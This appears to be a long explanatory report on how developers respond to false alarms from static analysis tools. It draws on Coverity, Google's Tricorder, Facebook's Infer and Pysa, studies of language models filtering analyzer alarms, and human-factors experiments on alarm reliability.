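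False alarms can start a cycle of distrust. Developers who have seen many of them expect the next warning to be false too, so they are more likely to dismiss a warning about a complicated bug than to work through it. They then count that warning as another false alarm and trust the tool even less. Bessey and colleagues saw correct warnings set off the same cycle, because developers tended to label warnings they did not understand as false.

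In one trial, the tool reported that a program wrote to the fifth entry of a four-entry array. The programmer insisted that the C standard allows writing one entry past the end, which it does not. After a heated argument, he or she proposed that they agree to disagree. Another programmer defended code that used a block of memory after releasing it, saying the program had not requested new memory in between.

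Suppose a tool raises 100 warnings, of which 20 are false. If developers also misunderstand 15 of the 80 correct warnings, they will count 35 as false, which puts the perceived rate above 30%. Better analysis cannot fix this, because those 15 warnings are already correct. Bessey and colleagues once expected technology to eliminate false alarms, but they gave up that hope because of this cycle.

Coverity's developers dropped checkers that worked. For many years, the tool did not report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. It could find these errors without much difficulty, but many users could not follow the explanations. The developers still used complicated analysis to suppress warnings, since users don't have to understand warnings they never see. The commercial tool therefore became far more sophisticated than the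 research version at removing false alarms, but in some ways worse at finding errors.

Customers also wanted the results to stay the same from one version to the next. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when it installed a new version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so much. Coverity's engineers tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release, which ruled out random searches and other methods whose effects they could not predict. Even a small change could exceed this limit. Chou and colleagues report that the number of reported errors fluctuated by 20% when a new version examined the two sides of each test in the opposite order.

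### Errors that the buyer cannot see

Customers complain about false alarms but rarely notice errors the tool misses. Chou and colleagues call the result a nasty dynamic. Engineers fix the false alarms that customers report, and each fix may cause the tool to miss a real error, which nobody reports. The developers can overlook such a loss too. Because of one mistake, the research version ignored most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

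This gives sellers a reason to make tools that raise few false alarms, even if they miss more errors. Suppose a program contains 100 errors. Tool A finds 40 of them and raises 5 false alarms, while tool B finds 80 and raises 50 false alarms. False alarms make up 11% of A's warnings and 38% of B's. A buyer who tries only A will see that its warnings are usually right, but won't see the 60 errors it missed.

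Some buyers tested the tool by planting errors in their code before a trial, and many checked whether it found important bugs from the past. These tests cover only errors that the buyer already knows about. Engler also hinted that a competitor whose warnings were almost all false might win a sale over a tool with fewer false alarms simply by reporting more warnings.

Missed errors matter less to a company that will fix only some of its bugs than to one that treats code without warnings as safe. Operators of AI filters face a similar imbalance, because people complain when a filter blocks their harmless requests but not when a harmful request passes unnoticed. An operator who responds only to complaints will therefore keep loosening the filter.

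*In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Livshits and colleagues, proposes a middle position. The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it covers all possible behavior of most features of a programming language but deliberately ignores a few difficult ones. One example is eval, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. If a sound analyzer cannot work out the text in advance, it must assume that eval can do anything, so it can prove little about the rest of the program. A soundy analyzer assumes that eval does nothing in such cases.

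The manifesto reports that its authors knew of no sound analyzer that could handle complete industrial programs in a mainstream language. Astrée's proofs for Airbus do not really contradict this, because Astrée accepts only part of C and Airbus's code stayed within that part. Smaragdakis (2016), a co-author of the manifesto, noted that analyses that are sound for a restricted version of a language are typically not sound for the full language.

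The manifesto also calls on toolmakers to state which features their analyzers ignore and to measure the effect, for instance by comparing an analyzer's predictions with what programs do when run. A claim to be sound except for eval means little if most large programs use eval. Measurements of missed errors are still uncommon. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that 182 papers showed only that a tool could find some vulnerabilities. Only 39 measured recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool found, and nine measured false alarms as a share of the correct items checked, the figure closest to a filter's false-block rate.

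### Sorting alarms with language models

A newer approach is to let an analyzer report freely and then have a language model discard the false alarms. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested this at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. They collected 433 alarms that the company's own analyzer, BkCheck, had raised on advertising software. Tencent's reviewers had judged 328 false and 105 real.

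Tencent is also a counterexample to the 30% limit. The false-alarm share was 76% in this sample, and over 90% counting alarms that the researchers had to leave out. Developers examined every alarm anyway because the company made this part of code review, and a second reviewer checked each alarm that the first had judged false. At about 10 minutes per review, reviewing the 328 false alarms twice took roughly 109 hours.

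Giving a model the alarm and the code with a basic prompt worked poorly. Depending on the model, it removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms and lost 16% to 38% of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, first uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold along the path to the suspected error, then has the model judge whether they can all hold together. This removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but still lost 12% to 25% of the real bugs.

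With Claude Opus 4, about 112 of the 433 alarms would remain, and about 17% of them would be false. That is within Coverity's 20% target, but the method would discard about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Tencent expects such a method to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and no version of LLM4PFA did. Du and colleagues therefore suggest using it to replace one round of human review. The count of lost bugs also depends on the reviewers' labels, because if reviewers had wrongly dismissed a real bug, discarding it would count as correct.

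Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, report another test at Tencent, in which a model used notes on past false alarms to judge new alarms. False alarms fell from 30 to 6 for one analyzer and from 149 to 8 for another. They do not report how many real bugs the method discarded, but their other figures suggest that it discarded many. For the first analyzer, the share of correct alarms rose from 42% to 68%. Combined with the false-alarm counts, these percentages imply that the number of real bugs reported fell from about 22 to about 13. The same calculation for the second analyzer gives a drop from about 277 to 45. The paper is weak evidence because it discusses some of its results as if they were still hypothetical.

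Results also vary with the code. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four sets of warnings that the models could not have seen in training. The best score for identifying false alarms, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. They also criticize an earlier study that tested its method on 43 alarms from real projects. All 43 were confirmed to be false, so the test could not show whether the method discards real bugs.

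### Why sorting forfeits a proof

Tencent used BkCheck to find bugs, so it could weigh the lost bugs against the time saved. A sound analyzer also guarantees that its list of alarms includes every error of the class it covers. If a model removes alarms from the list, the guarantee holds for the shorter list only if the model never removes an alarm for a real error.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single execution that triggers a bug confirms it, whereas dismissing an alarm means claiming that no execution can trigger the bug. A model's explanation may be persuasive without establishing this. In aviation, the guidance document DO-333 sets the same standard. Chapman explains in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software* that DO-333 recognizes a method as formal analysis only if it never asserts an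 untrue property.

In Airbus's first run with Astrée, at least two of the 467 alarms were true. Suppose a model filtered those alarms and kept each real error with a probability of 88%, the highest rate that LLM4PFA reached at Tencent. If its mistakes were independent, it would keep both errors with a probability of 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%. In the other 23% of cases, the engineers would receive a shorter list with no sign that at least one real error was missing. They could also miss further errors, because a true alarm can conceal errors in later code.

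Li and colleagues describe a bug that both a model and human reviewers had overlooked in an Android sound driver. The driver rejects any input above 16 but accepts negative ones. It copies the input into a smaller variable, n, which keeps only the last 32 bits, and then writes to entries 1 to n − 1 of a 16-entry array, numbered 0 to 15. An input of −4,294,967,279 passes the check but becomes 17 when copied into n, so the driver writes to entry 16, outside the array.

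To avoid such mistakes, they built Evident, in which the model writes a small program that prepares the data the suspicious code needs and then runs that code. Evident discards the alarm only if the sound analyzer Frama-C proves that the error cannot occur in this program.

The model could still hide a bug by writing the wrong program. If it limited the driver's input to the normal range of 0 to 16, Frama-C would correctly find no error in that program, although the real driver has one. A wrong fact about the hardware could make Astrée miss a real error in the same way. Evident therefore lets every numeric input take any value its type allows and checks that the analysis reaches the suspicious line.

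Li and colleagues tested Evident on 200 Android alarms, 40 of which were real bugs. They compared it with two systems in which the model decides: BugLens, made for sorting alarms, and Codex, a general coding agent.

| Alarms | Who decides | False alarms discarded | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent: 328 false, 105 real | LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | about 308 | about 13 |
| Tencent | LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | about 321 | about 26 |
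| Android: 160 false, 40 real | BugLens with GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 |
| Android | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 |
| Android | Codex with GPT-5.5, told to avoid discarding real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| Android | Frama-C, on programs written by GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 |

Telling Codex to be careful saved seven real bugs and kept only one more false alarm, but Codex still discarded 11 of the 40 real bugs. Leaving the decision to Frama-C saved all 40 and kept 21 to 25 more false alarms than the other methods. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision using Frama-C's results, it discarded four real bugs and removed slightly fewer false alarms than Frama-C alone.

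Evident provides no proof about the original driver either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks catch only certain mistakes in the programs the model writes. Evident lost none of the real bugs in the test, but there were only 40, so its true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

A model can help with a sound analyzer's alarms without weakening the proof if it discards none of them. It could rank the alarms so that engineers see the most likely errors first but still examine every alarm. It could also suggest hints like those Airbus gave Astrée, such as where to split cases, since a bad hint cannot invalidate the proof.

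## Google and Facebook on where and when developers accept a warning

Coverity's makers learned how people react to false alarms mostly from sales visits and support calls. Google and Facebook ran analyzers on their own code, so they could record what their engineers did about each warning. At both companies, engineers left many correct warnings unfixed when they received them outside their normal work, so a low false-alarm share did not by itself make a tool useful.

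### Three attempts to introduce FindBugs

The analyzer FindBugs searches Java programs for code patterns that often cause bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how a small Google team tried three times to make FindBugs part of engineers' daily work and failed each time.

In 2006, the team began running FindBugs every night over all of Google's Java code and listing the results on a dashboard, where engineers could look up warnings about their projects. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard because doing so interrupted their usual work and they then had to tell new warnings from old ones.

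The team then reviewed each night's new warnings itself and filed bug reports about the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports about 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed.

Doubts about accuracy were not the main reason the engineers left the rest unfixed. Microsoft (2009), announcing a talk by FindBugs co-creator William Pugh, reports that over 80% of the engineers' verdicts that week were "should fix" or "must fix". Sadowski and colleagues concluded that many of the warnings pointed to actual bugs but a significant fraction were not important enough to fix. Microsoft also reports that more than 1,500 issues disappeared from Google's code within several days, far more than 640. The two counts may define a fix differently, but even 1,500 is only 38% of the warnings reviewed.

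The team then moved the warnings into code review. At Google, another engineer reviews every change before it enters the shared code. FindBugs ran automatically on each proposed change and posted its warnings as review comments. Engineers could suppress false alarms and hide low-confidence warnings.

Google dropped this system in 2011, when it replaced its review software. Engineers had lost confidence in FindBugs because it raised too many warnings they saw no reason to act on. The personal filters also caused trouble, because colleagues working on the same code saw different warnings. *Tricorder*, a second Google paper, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, adds that results were often late or out of date. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs by hand, 20 of them just once.

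Engineers saw these comments at a convenient time, during code review, but still stopped trusting the warnings. Google and Facebook both later succeeded with warnings shown at the same stage.

### False alarms as developers see them

After FindBugs, Google's toolmakers began measuring "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers saw but took no positive action on, whether or not the warnings were correct.

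One check at Google warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function filled in only %s placeholders and ignored the other kinds that programmers knew from similar functions. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong because the numbers of placeholders and arguments matched, but the warning was right every time. The team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only %s, and the complaints stopped.

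Coverity's makers responded to the same problem by holding back their concurrency checker, but Google's example shows that better wording is sometimes enough. Developers had misread the message in 75% of the complaints they filed about another of Google's analyzers.

A tool can also score better on the new measure than on the false-alarm share. In a later book chapter on its analyzers, Google describes a check on Java hash tables, which store values under keys. Their "contains" method searches the values, but many programmers who call it mean to search the keys. If a programmer did mean to search the values, the warning is a false alarm. But Google does not count it as an effective false positive if the programmer responds by switching to "containsValue", an equivalent method that is easier to understand.

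Suppose a check gives 100 warnings, 30 of them false. Developers fix all 70 real errors and also accept the suggested change for 25 of the false alarms. The false-alarm share is 30%, but only 5% of the warnings are effective false positives. If all 100 warnings were correct and developers ignored 40 of them, the false-alarm share would be zero, but 40% would be effective false positives. Google's limits are therefore not directly comparable with Coverity's 20% target.

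### No false alarms when a check stops the build

Google set two limits, depending on where a warning appears. The stricter one applies to the compiler. Google's engineers tended to ignore compiler warnings, so the company now either makes a check an error, which stops the build until someone changes the code, or leaves it out of the compiler.

A check that stops the build must produce no effective false positives. Developers can ignore a mistaken comment, but a mistaken build error forces them to change correct code before continuing. (Users likewise cannot ignore an AI filter that blocks their request.) Even a very low error rate would be disruptive. The *Tricorder* paper reports more than 800,000 builds per workday at Google, so a check that wrongly stopped one build in 1,000 would interrupt people more than 800 times a day.

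Google meets this limit by choosing simple checks and trying them on its whole codebase first. The first such check for Java looked for a common mistake in calls to a function that tests for missing values. The function takes a value and an error message. If a programmer swaps them, the function tests the message, which is never missing, so the test always passes. A computer can detect this mistake from a single line of code.

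Before turning on a check, the team runs it over all existing code, generates a correction for each violation and sends the corrections to the engineers responsible for the code. Once those engineers approve the corrections, the team turns the check into an error, which then stops only new violations. This cleanup takes other engineers some time, but few seem to mind. In a survey of those who had received corrections, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively. By January 2018, 162 people had contributed 733 checks.

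Airbus reached zero false alarms through a more precise analysis, whereas Google's compiler checks reach zero by leaving out any kind of error they cannot identify reliably. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that many of the omitted problems are serious. Google's result also depends on the code being checked, because the company can accept a check that would raise false alarms on an unusual programming style if its own engineers never use that style.

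### A limit of 10% for comments in code review

The looser limit applies to Tricorder, which replaced FindBugs in code review. Up to 10% of an analyzer's warnings may be effective false positives. Tricorder runs many analyzers on each proposed change and posts their warnings as comments, by default mostly on the lines the change affects. Authors and reviewers already expect some review comments to be mistaken, and the author need not follow them.

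Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author initially chose 10% "somewhat arbitrarily". They add that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. The *Tricorder* paper names Coverity as one of these, although Coverity's developers gave their target as less than 20%. Neither Google paper describes an experiment comparing 10% with other limits.

In Google's own accounts, the Tricorder team disables analyzers that exceed its 10% limit on false positives. This shows how Google enforces its rule, but not that developers stop tolerating analyzers at that rate. Later writers have nevertheless treated the limit as a finding about developers. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), for example, states that Google's developers routinely dismissed or disabled analyzers with false-positive rates above about 10%.

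Another reason for the limit is that managers at Google typically do not require engineers to use static analysis, so engineers will stop using a tool that annoys them. The developers whom Du and colleagues studied at Tencent had to use static analysis.

### What Google's clicks measured

Before adding an analyzer to Tricorder, its developers run it on existing code and check a sample of the warnings by hand. After that, Google relies on buttons beside each comment. Anyone in the review can click "Not useful", a reviewer can click "Please fix", and the author can click "Apply fix" to accept an automatic correction. Sadowski and colleagues defined the not-useful rate in 2015 as

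"Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

An analyzer with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its developers must show that they are improving it. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may turn it off immediately. In one case, a bug in an analyzer that checks documentation caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. Its developer used complaints from users to find the bug and released a fix nine weeks later.

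In late 2014, the rate for all of Tricorder was typically about 5%. Without the analyzers on probation it was below 4%, and the most successful analyzers had rates of 0% to 3%.

These figures only approximate the rate of effective false positives. Google's definition includes warnings that a developer reads and ignores, but the formula omits them because they produce no click. Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, while people clicked "Please fix" 716 times and "Not useful" 48 times, so fewer than 1% of findings received either click. Most of the others were on unchanged lines and did not appear in the review, but Google could not tell how many of the remaining findings people had seen and ignored.

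The clicks also leave out successes, because many developers correct a problem before the reviewer sees it or in their own editor. The true share of effective false positives could therefore be higher or lower than 5%. Sadowski and colleagues present the clicks as an imperfect measure of quality but a good signal of annoyance.

Google's later chapter puts the overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%. This figure probably comes from the clicks too. By 2018, developers were clicking "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, and 250 out of 5,250 is 4.8%.

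A "Please fix" click also does not show that the author agreed with the warning. Reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with all their comments, so some authors may make a change just to get their code accepted.

The clicks are useful only if people see the warnings. Tricorder's users could at first hide the results of analyzers they disliked. When Google removed this option, users complained immediately, and the team discovered faults that the settings had concealed. For example, a C++ style checker had also been running on files in Objective-C, a different language, where its warnings were wrong. Objective-C programmers had hidden the warnings without reporting the problem.

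### Infer's two deployments

Facebook acquired Infer, its best-known analyzer, in 2013 by buying the startup that had developed it. Infer looks for errors such as using a null pointer or failing to release memory. Unlike most of Google's checks, it can follow an error through a chain of functions.

In 2014, Facebook's analysis team ran Infer every night on the code of its Android app. Team members reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to resolve them. The team had worked hard to bring the false-alarm share down to what they believed was less than 20%, but the developers fixed almost nothing.

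The team then had Infer comment on proposed changes during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, calls the comparison "a stark lesson" in his slides *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*.

Infer had to comment on a change before its review ended. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues report in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that a full analysis could take more than four hours, while comments had to appear within about ten minutes. Infer therefore stores a summary of each function from the nightly run, recording what the function needs to run safely and what will be true when it finishes. When someone changes a function, Infer reanalyzes only that function and those that depend on it, and uses the stored summaries for the rest.

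Suppose a summary records that a function may return a null pointer. If a developer adds a call to this function and uses the result without checking it for null, Infer can report the error without analyzing the function again.

The share of warnings that are false can differ widely from the share that developers don't act on. If 20% of the nightly issues were false, 80% were real, yet nearly all the nightly issues would be effective false positives by Google's definition. In code review, fewer than 30% of issues would be. If 20% of the code-review issues were also false and developers acted only on real errors, they fixed at least 70 of every 80 real errors.

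### What the comparison controls for

Both deployments used the same analyzer, and the team described its false-alarm share as the same in both, so better analysis cannot explain why developers began to fix the issues. Chance is also unlikely to explain the change, because even with only 20 to 30 issues, a true fix rate of 70% would almost never produce a result close to zero.

But Facebook changed several other things at the same time. The nightly list covered all the code, including old code already in use, whereas the comments covered only errors that a new change had introduced. The team chose who received the nightly issues, while the comments went to the author of the change. Reviewers could also see whether the author had ignored the comments.

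Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first is that a developer who receives a report about unrelated code has to put aside the current problem and recall or learn how the other code works, whereas a developer whose change is under review already has that code in mind. The second is that an issue in old code may have little to do with the recipient's work, and the person who caused it may have left the company.

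Google's surveys suggest that the age of the code also matters. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers considered 74% of the problems the compiler had caught in new code to be real, but only 21% of the same kinds of problem in code already in use. The researchers attribute this to a survivor effect: by the time code is in use, testing and review have probably caught its most harmful errors. Developers at Facebook may therefore have ignored the nightly issues partly because those issues mattered less.

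The false-alarm share may also have been higher for the nightly list, since old code probably contains fewer real errors.

A cleaner experiment would take warnings about new changes, show a random half during code review, and show the other half to the same developers a week later. Facebook did not do this, so its result supports combining new code, the right person and a convenient moment, but does not show how much each contributed. Google's experience with FindBugs shows that this combination can fail if developers see too little value in the warnings.

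Calcagno and colleagues also chose carefully which warnings developers saw first. They wanted to build trust before adding more types of error, so they began with a few, mainly null pointers and unreleased resources, that Facebook's records showed were common causes of crashes on Android.

### Counting fixes instead of false alarms

Facebook's team chose to track the share of reports that developers acted on. In a 2016 talk at the programming conference CurryOn, O'Hearn argued for this measure over the traditional false-positive rate.

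Facebook tracked developers' actions partly because it could record them automatically, since a report disappears when a developer updates the change to remove the problem. To calculate the false-alarm share, someone would have to decide whether each report is true, which would take an enormous amount of time in a large codebase that changes thousands of times a day.

The other reason was that a tool with a low share of false alarms is not necessarily useful. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) note in *RacerD* that developers may ignore a tool that is nearly always right. They wanted an effective signal, their term for reports that developers value, and considered speed and placement part of it.

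RacerD is a part of Infer that looks for data races. In a data race, two threads use the same memory at the same time without coordination, and at least one of them changes it. The team hoped to prove that a program had no races, and expected a first version to take about two years. In late 2016, engineers who were about to make part of Facebook's Android app multithreaded asked for help on a much shorter schedule.

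The team gave up the proof and built RacerD, which reports only likely races. Checking every possible order of events was impractical, because a computer checking a billion orders per second would need 3.4 million years for two threads with 40 instructions each. RacerD instead records which memory each function uses and whether a lock protects each use, then looks for pairs of uses that could conflict.

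Over the next year or so, developers fixed more than 2,500 issues reported by RacerD. They acted on only about half of its reports, compared with over 70% for Infer's earlier checks. But they told the team they valued the reports because races are hard to find by other means. Facebook's engineers had asked for such warnings and needed them for a project already under way, which probably made them more willing than Coverity's customers to work through difficult reports.

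The share of reports acted on has its own weaknesses. A developer may change correct code just to make a comment go away, which counts as a success, or postpone fixing a real but minor error, which counts as a failure. A team could also raise the figure by reporting only the most obvious errors. To guard against this, Facebook used crash records, security reviews and reports from outside researchers to look for errors that its tools should have reported but did not. This partly makes up for the lack of complaints about missed errors, which Coverity's developers had also noticed, but it counts only the misses found in some other way.

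### Security alarms and Zoncolan

Facebook accepted more false alarms where a missed error could do more harm, so it tolerated more about possible crashes than about style, and more still about security and privacy. Developers lose little when an analyzer fails to suggest a better style, but an attacker may exploit a missed security flaw for a long time before anyone notices. According to Google's chapter, reviewers may also accept a much higher false-alarm rate from analyses that identify critical security problems.

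Zoncolan was the main security analyzer for Facebook's website. According to Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019), the tool could examine more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. It uses abstract interpretation, the method behind Astrée, to follow user input and check whether it can reach a sensitive part of the program. Facebook does not claim that the tool finds every flaw.

Zoncolan can detect a flaw that involved a page for adding people to a group. The page built a web address by attaching a user name to a fixed beginning. Because two dots in such an address mean "go up one level", an attacker could enter dots and slashes instead of a name and redirect the page to another form, such as the one that deletes an account. To find this flaw, Zoncolan must trace the name from where the user enters it, through another function, to the form that uses it. In a real program, the path may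 run through many functions, and if Zoncolan cannot determine which function a call will reach, it considers all possible functions. This helps it avoid missing flaws but can produce false alarms.

Facebook divided these alarms by how reliable each type had proved, and sent only some of them to ordinary developers. The table shows how Zoncolan's findings reached people in 2018, when the tool helped find more than 1,100 issues that required immediate action.

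| Who dealt with the alarm first | Which alarms | Share of the issues found |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the change | Types with very few false alarms | 46% |
| The security engineer on call | Types that needed an expert's judgment | 33% |
| Other security engineers | Mostly results of new rules, run on existing code | 21% |

The on-call engineers examined alarms before a change entered the shared code and could block the change if the danger was real. They dealt with about 360 of the 1,100 issues. Facebook would probably have missed many of these if it had shown only alarms reliable enough to go straight to developers. It could keep the less reliable alarms without frustrating its developers, but the on-call engineers had to spend time checking them.

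The specialists also helped improve the analyzer. When they found a false alarm, they explained the mistake to Zoncolan's developers, who refined the rule. A new type of alarm went first to security engineers, and Facebook enabled it on new code changes only after extensive testing. By 2019, about a third of the types had reached that stage. People acted on roughly 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and Facebook knew of about 11 flaws that the tool should have caught but missed.

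Facebook's *Pysa* gives the false-alarm share for a related tool, a Python analyzer that the company used on the code behind Instagram. In the first half of 2020, Pysa reported 330 issues in proposed changes. Of these, 49 were significant, 131 were real but less severe because of other circumstances, and 150, or 45%, were false, about three for every significant issue.

This share is more than twice Coverity's target, yet Facebook was satisfied with it. Pysa had found 44% of the security issues that engineers discovered in Instagram's server code during those six months. It also produced only 330 reports in 26 weeks, or about 13 a week, of which about six were false. Its main users were security engineers whose job included examining such reports. A team can manage six false alarms a week even if they make up nearly half of its reports, but if it had thousands of reports, the same share of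 false alarms would take up most of its time.

The average also covers types of alarm with very different false-alarm rates. Facebook says engineers refined some types until every report was valid, so the false-alarm share among the remaining types must have been higher than 45%. As with Zoncolan, Facebook took these differences into account when deciding whether to send a report directly to the developer or to a security engineer.

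## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to false alarms

Coverity's makers, Google and Facebook all reported that people stop paying attention to a tool that wastes their time, but each was describing its own products and users. Other researchers have questioned developers about this and run experiments with alarms. The experiments mostly confirm that people respond less often, or more slowly, to alarms that are often false. The effect is much weaker when people can check an alarm themselves, and a study of air traffic controllers found no sign of it.

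### What developers say they will accept

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. Sixteen were professionals at one large company and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. Most also ran an analyzer during the interview and explained what they were doing.

All 20 people interviewed by Johnson and colleagues thought static analysis tools were worth using. Fourteen complained about the tools' output, which included false alarms but also long or badly organized lists of warnings. More complained about warnings they could not understand (19), tools that were hard to configure (17) and tools that fitted poorly into their work (15). Some felt that false alarms would be less of a burden if the tools presented their results better. The sample is small, and the interviewers explained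 their research goals at the start, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the answers. But the complaints are consistent with Google's experience that developers distrust even correct warnings if the wording is unclear.

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, conducted a larger survey, asking developers what share of an analyzer's warnings could be false before they would find it unacceptable. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers, and 375 replied. Ninety percent would accept 5% false warnings, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%.

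Christakis and Bird advise toolmakers to aim for a false-alarm share no higher than 15% to 20%. Their survey results suggest a stricter limit, because 53% of respondents would reject a tool at 15% and 76% would reject it at 20%. If Coverity had only just met its target of less than 20%, it would therefore have satisfied only a minority of these developers.

The respondents were more divided over whether to miss some real errors in exchange for fewer false alarms. When they had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms and 50.7% preferred to find more real errors. But when they ranked the problems they had met with analyzers, false alarms came third, after unsuitable default checks and poor warning messages, while missed errors came near the bottom. One possible reason for the difference is that users rarely notice missed errors, as Coverity's makers found.

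These answers are predictions about how people would behave, and the survey's evidence on what they actually did is weaker. Only 9% of the respondents, about 34 people, had used analyzers and then stopped. The three most common reasons were that their team no longer required it (24%), that they could not find a suitable tool (21%) and that they had moved to a team or company that did not use one (18%). False alarms were not among these three, although Christakis and Bird list "High false positive rates lead to disuse" among their findings. False alarms may be why some of the others stopped, and may also have deterred some of the 30% who did not use analyzers at all.

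Developers at other companies did not behave as these stated limits would predict. Tencent's developers examined every alarm even though most were false. At Facebook, most of the issues Infer reported in nightly runs were probably real, but developers fixed almost none of them.

### Matching responses to an alarm's reliability

Laboratory experiments can record what people do when alarms are false at a known rate. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and sounded alarms while they worked. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true.

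About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, a habit known as probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true. Responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. If 25% of alarms are true, ignoring all of them is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right 62.5% of the time.

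These calculations treat a needless response and a missed emergency as equally bad. In practice, a missed emergency usually costs more. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, L the loss that a response would prevent and C the cost of a needless response, a person should respond whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is ten times C, this holds whenever more than one alarm in 11 is true. If 25% of alarms were true, it would be worth responding to all of them, but a person who matched their response rate to that percentage would ignore three-quarters of the real emergencies.

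Later work shows that this behavior depends on whether people can check an alarm. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 people, varying the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% by changing how often real faults occurred.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left many unanswered, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against other data, although this took time away from another task. The effect was much smaller. It stayed small when Manzey and colleagues made checking more laborious, but adding another task did affect how people responded.

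There is no agreed point at which the effect begins. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and clearly slowed down only when 25% were. They also cite Bliss's review of his own studies, which suggests that probability matching is less universal than the 1995 experiment implied. When people could not check alarms, up to 52% of them responded to all or none, compared with at most 12% when they could.

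Programmers can usually check a warning by reading the code, which may help explain why Tencent's reviewers could work with so many false alarms. We can learn little from the experiments about AI filters that block requests, because participants could always ignore an alarm and continue.

### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students in four groups to find out whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range.

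Three of the groups had an automatic aid that gave a spoken warning when it detected a failure. One group's aid was perfect, another's raised false alarms and the third's missed failures. The participants knew which kind of error to expect. Each completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half of the trials contained a failure.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time to a failure |
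|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%), but the one that raised false alarms hurt performance more. Students who used it took more than twice as long to respond as students with no aid and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. Students who used the aid that missed failures did about as well as those with no aid.

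The students reported a failure after 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, which suggests that they usually checked the gauge before deciding. Checking took time even when the alarm was true. They responded to true alarms in 1.69 seconds, whereas students with the miss-prone aid, who knew that every alarm was true, took 0.37 seconds.

False alarms also affected what the students did while the aid was silent. Even on trials without an alarm, they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, probably because they were watching the gauge. They could have ignored it until the aid sounded an alarm, since this aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The frequent interruptions may also have distracted the students.

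The result does not show that false alarms are worse than misses in general, because the students could read the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone aid did not flag. A programmer is much less likely to notice an error that an analyzer has missed.

The false alarms were also far more frequent than Pysa's. The aid raised one on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure (80%), so the students heard a false alarm almost every minute, while Pysa produced about six a week for a whole team. The share of alarms that were false was similar, at 32 of 72 (44%) for the aid and 45% for Pysa, which Facebook accepted.

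### The reliability below which an aid does harm

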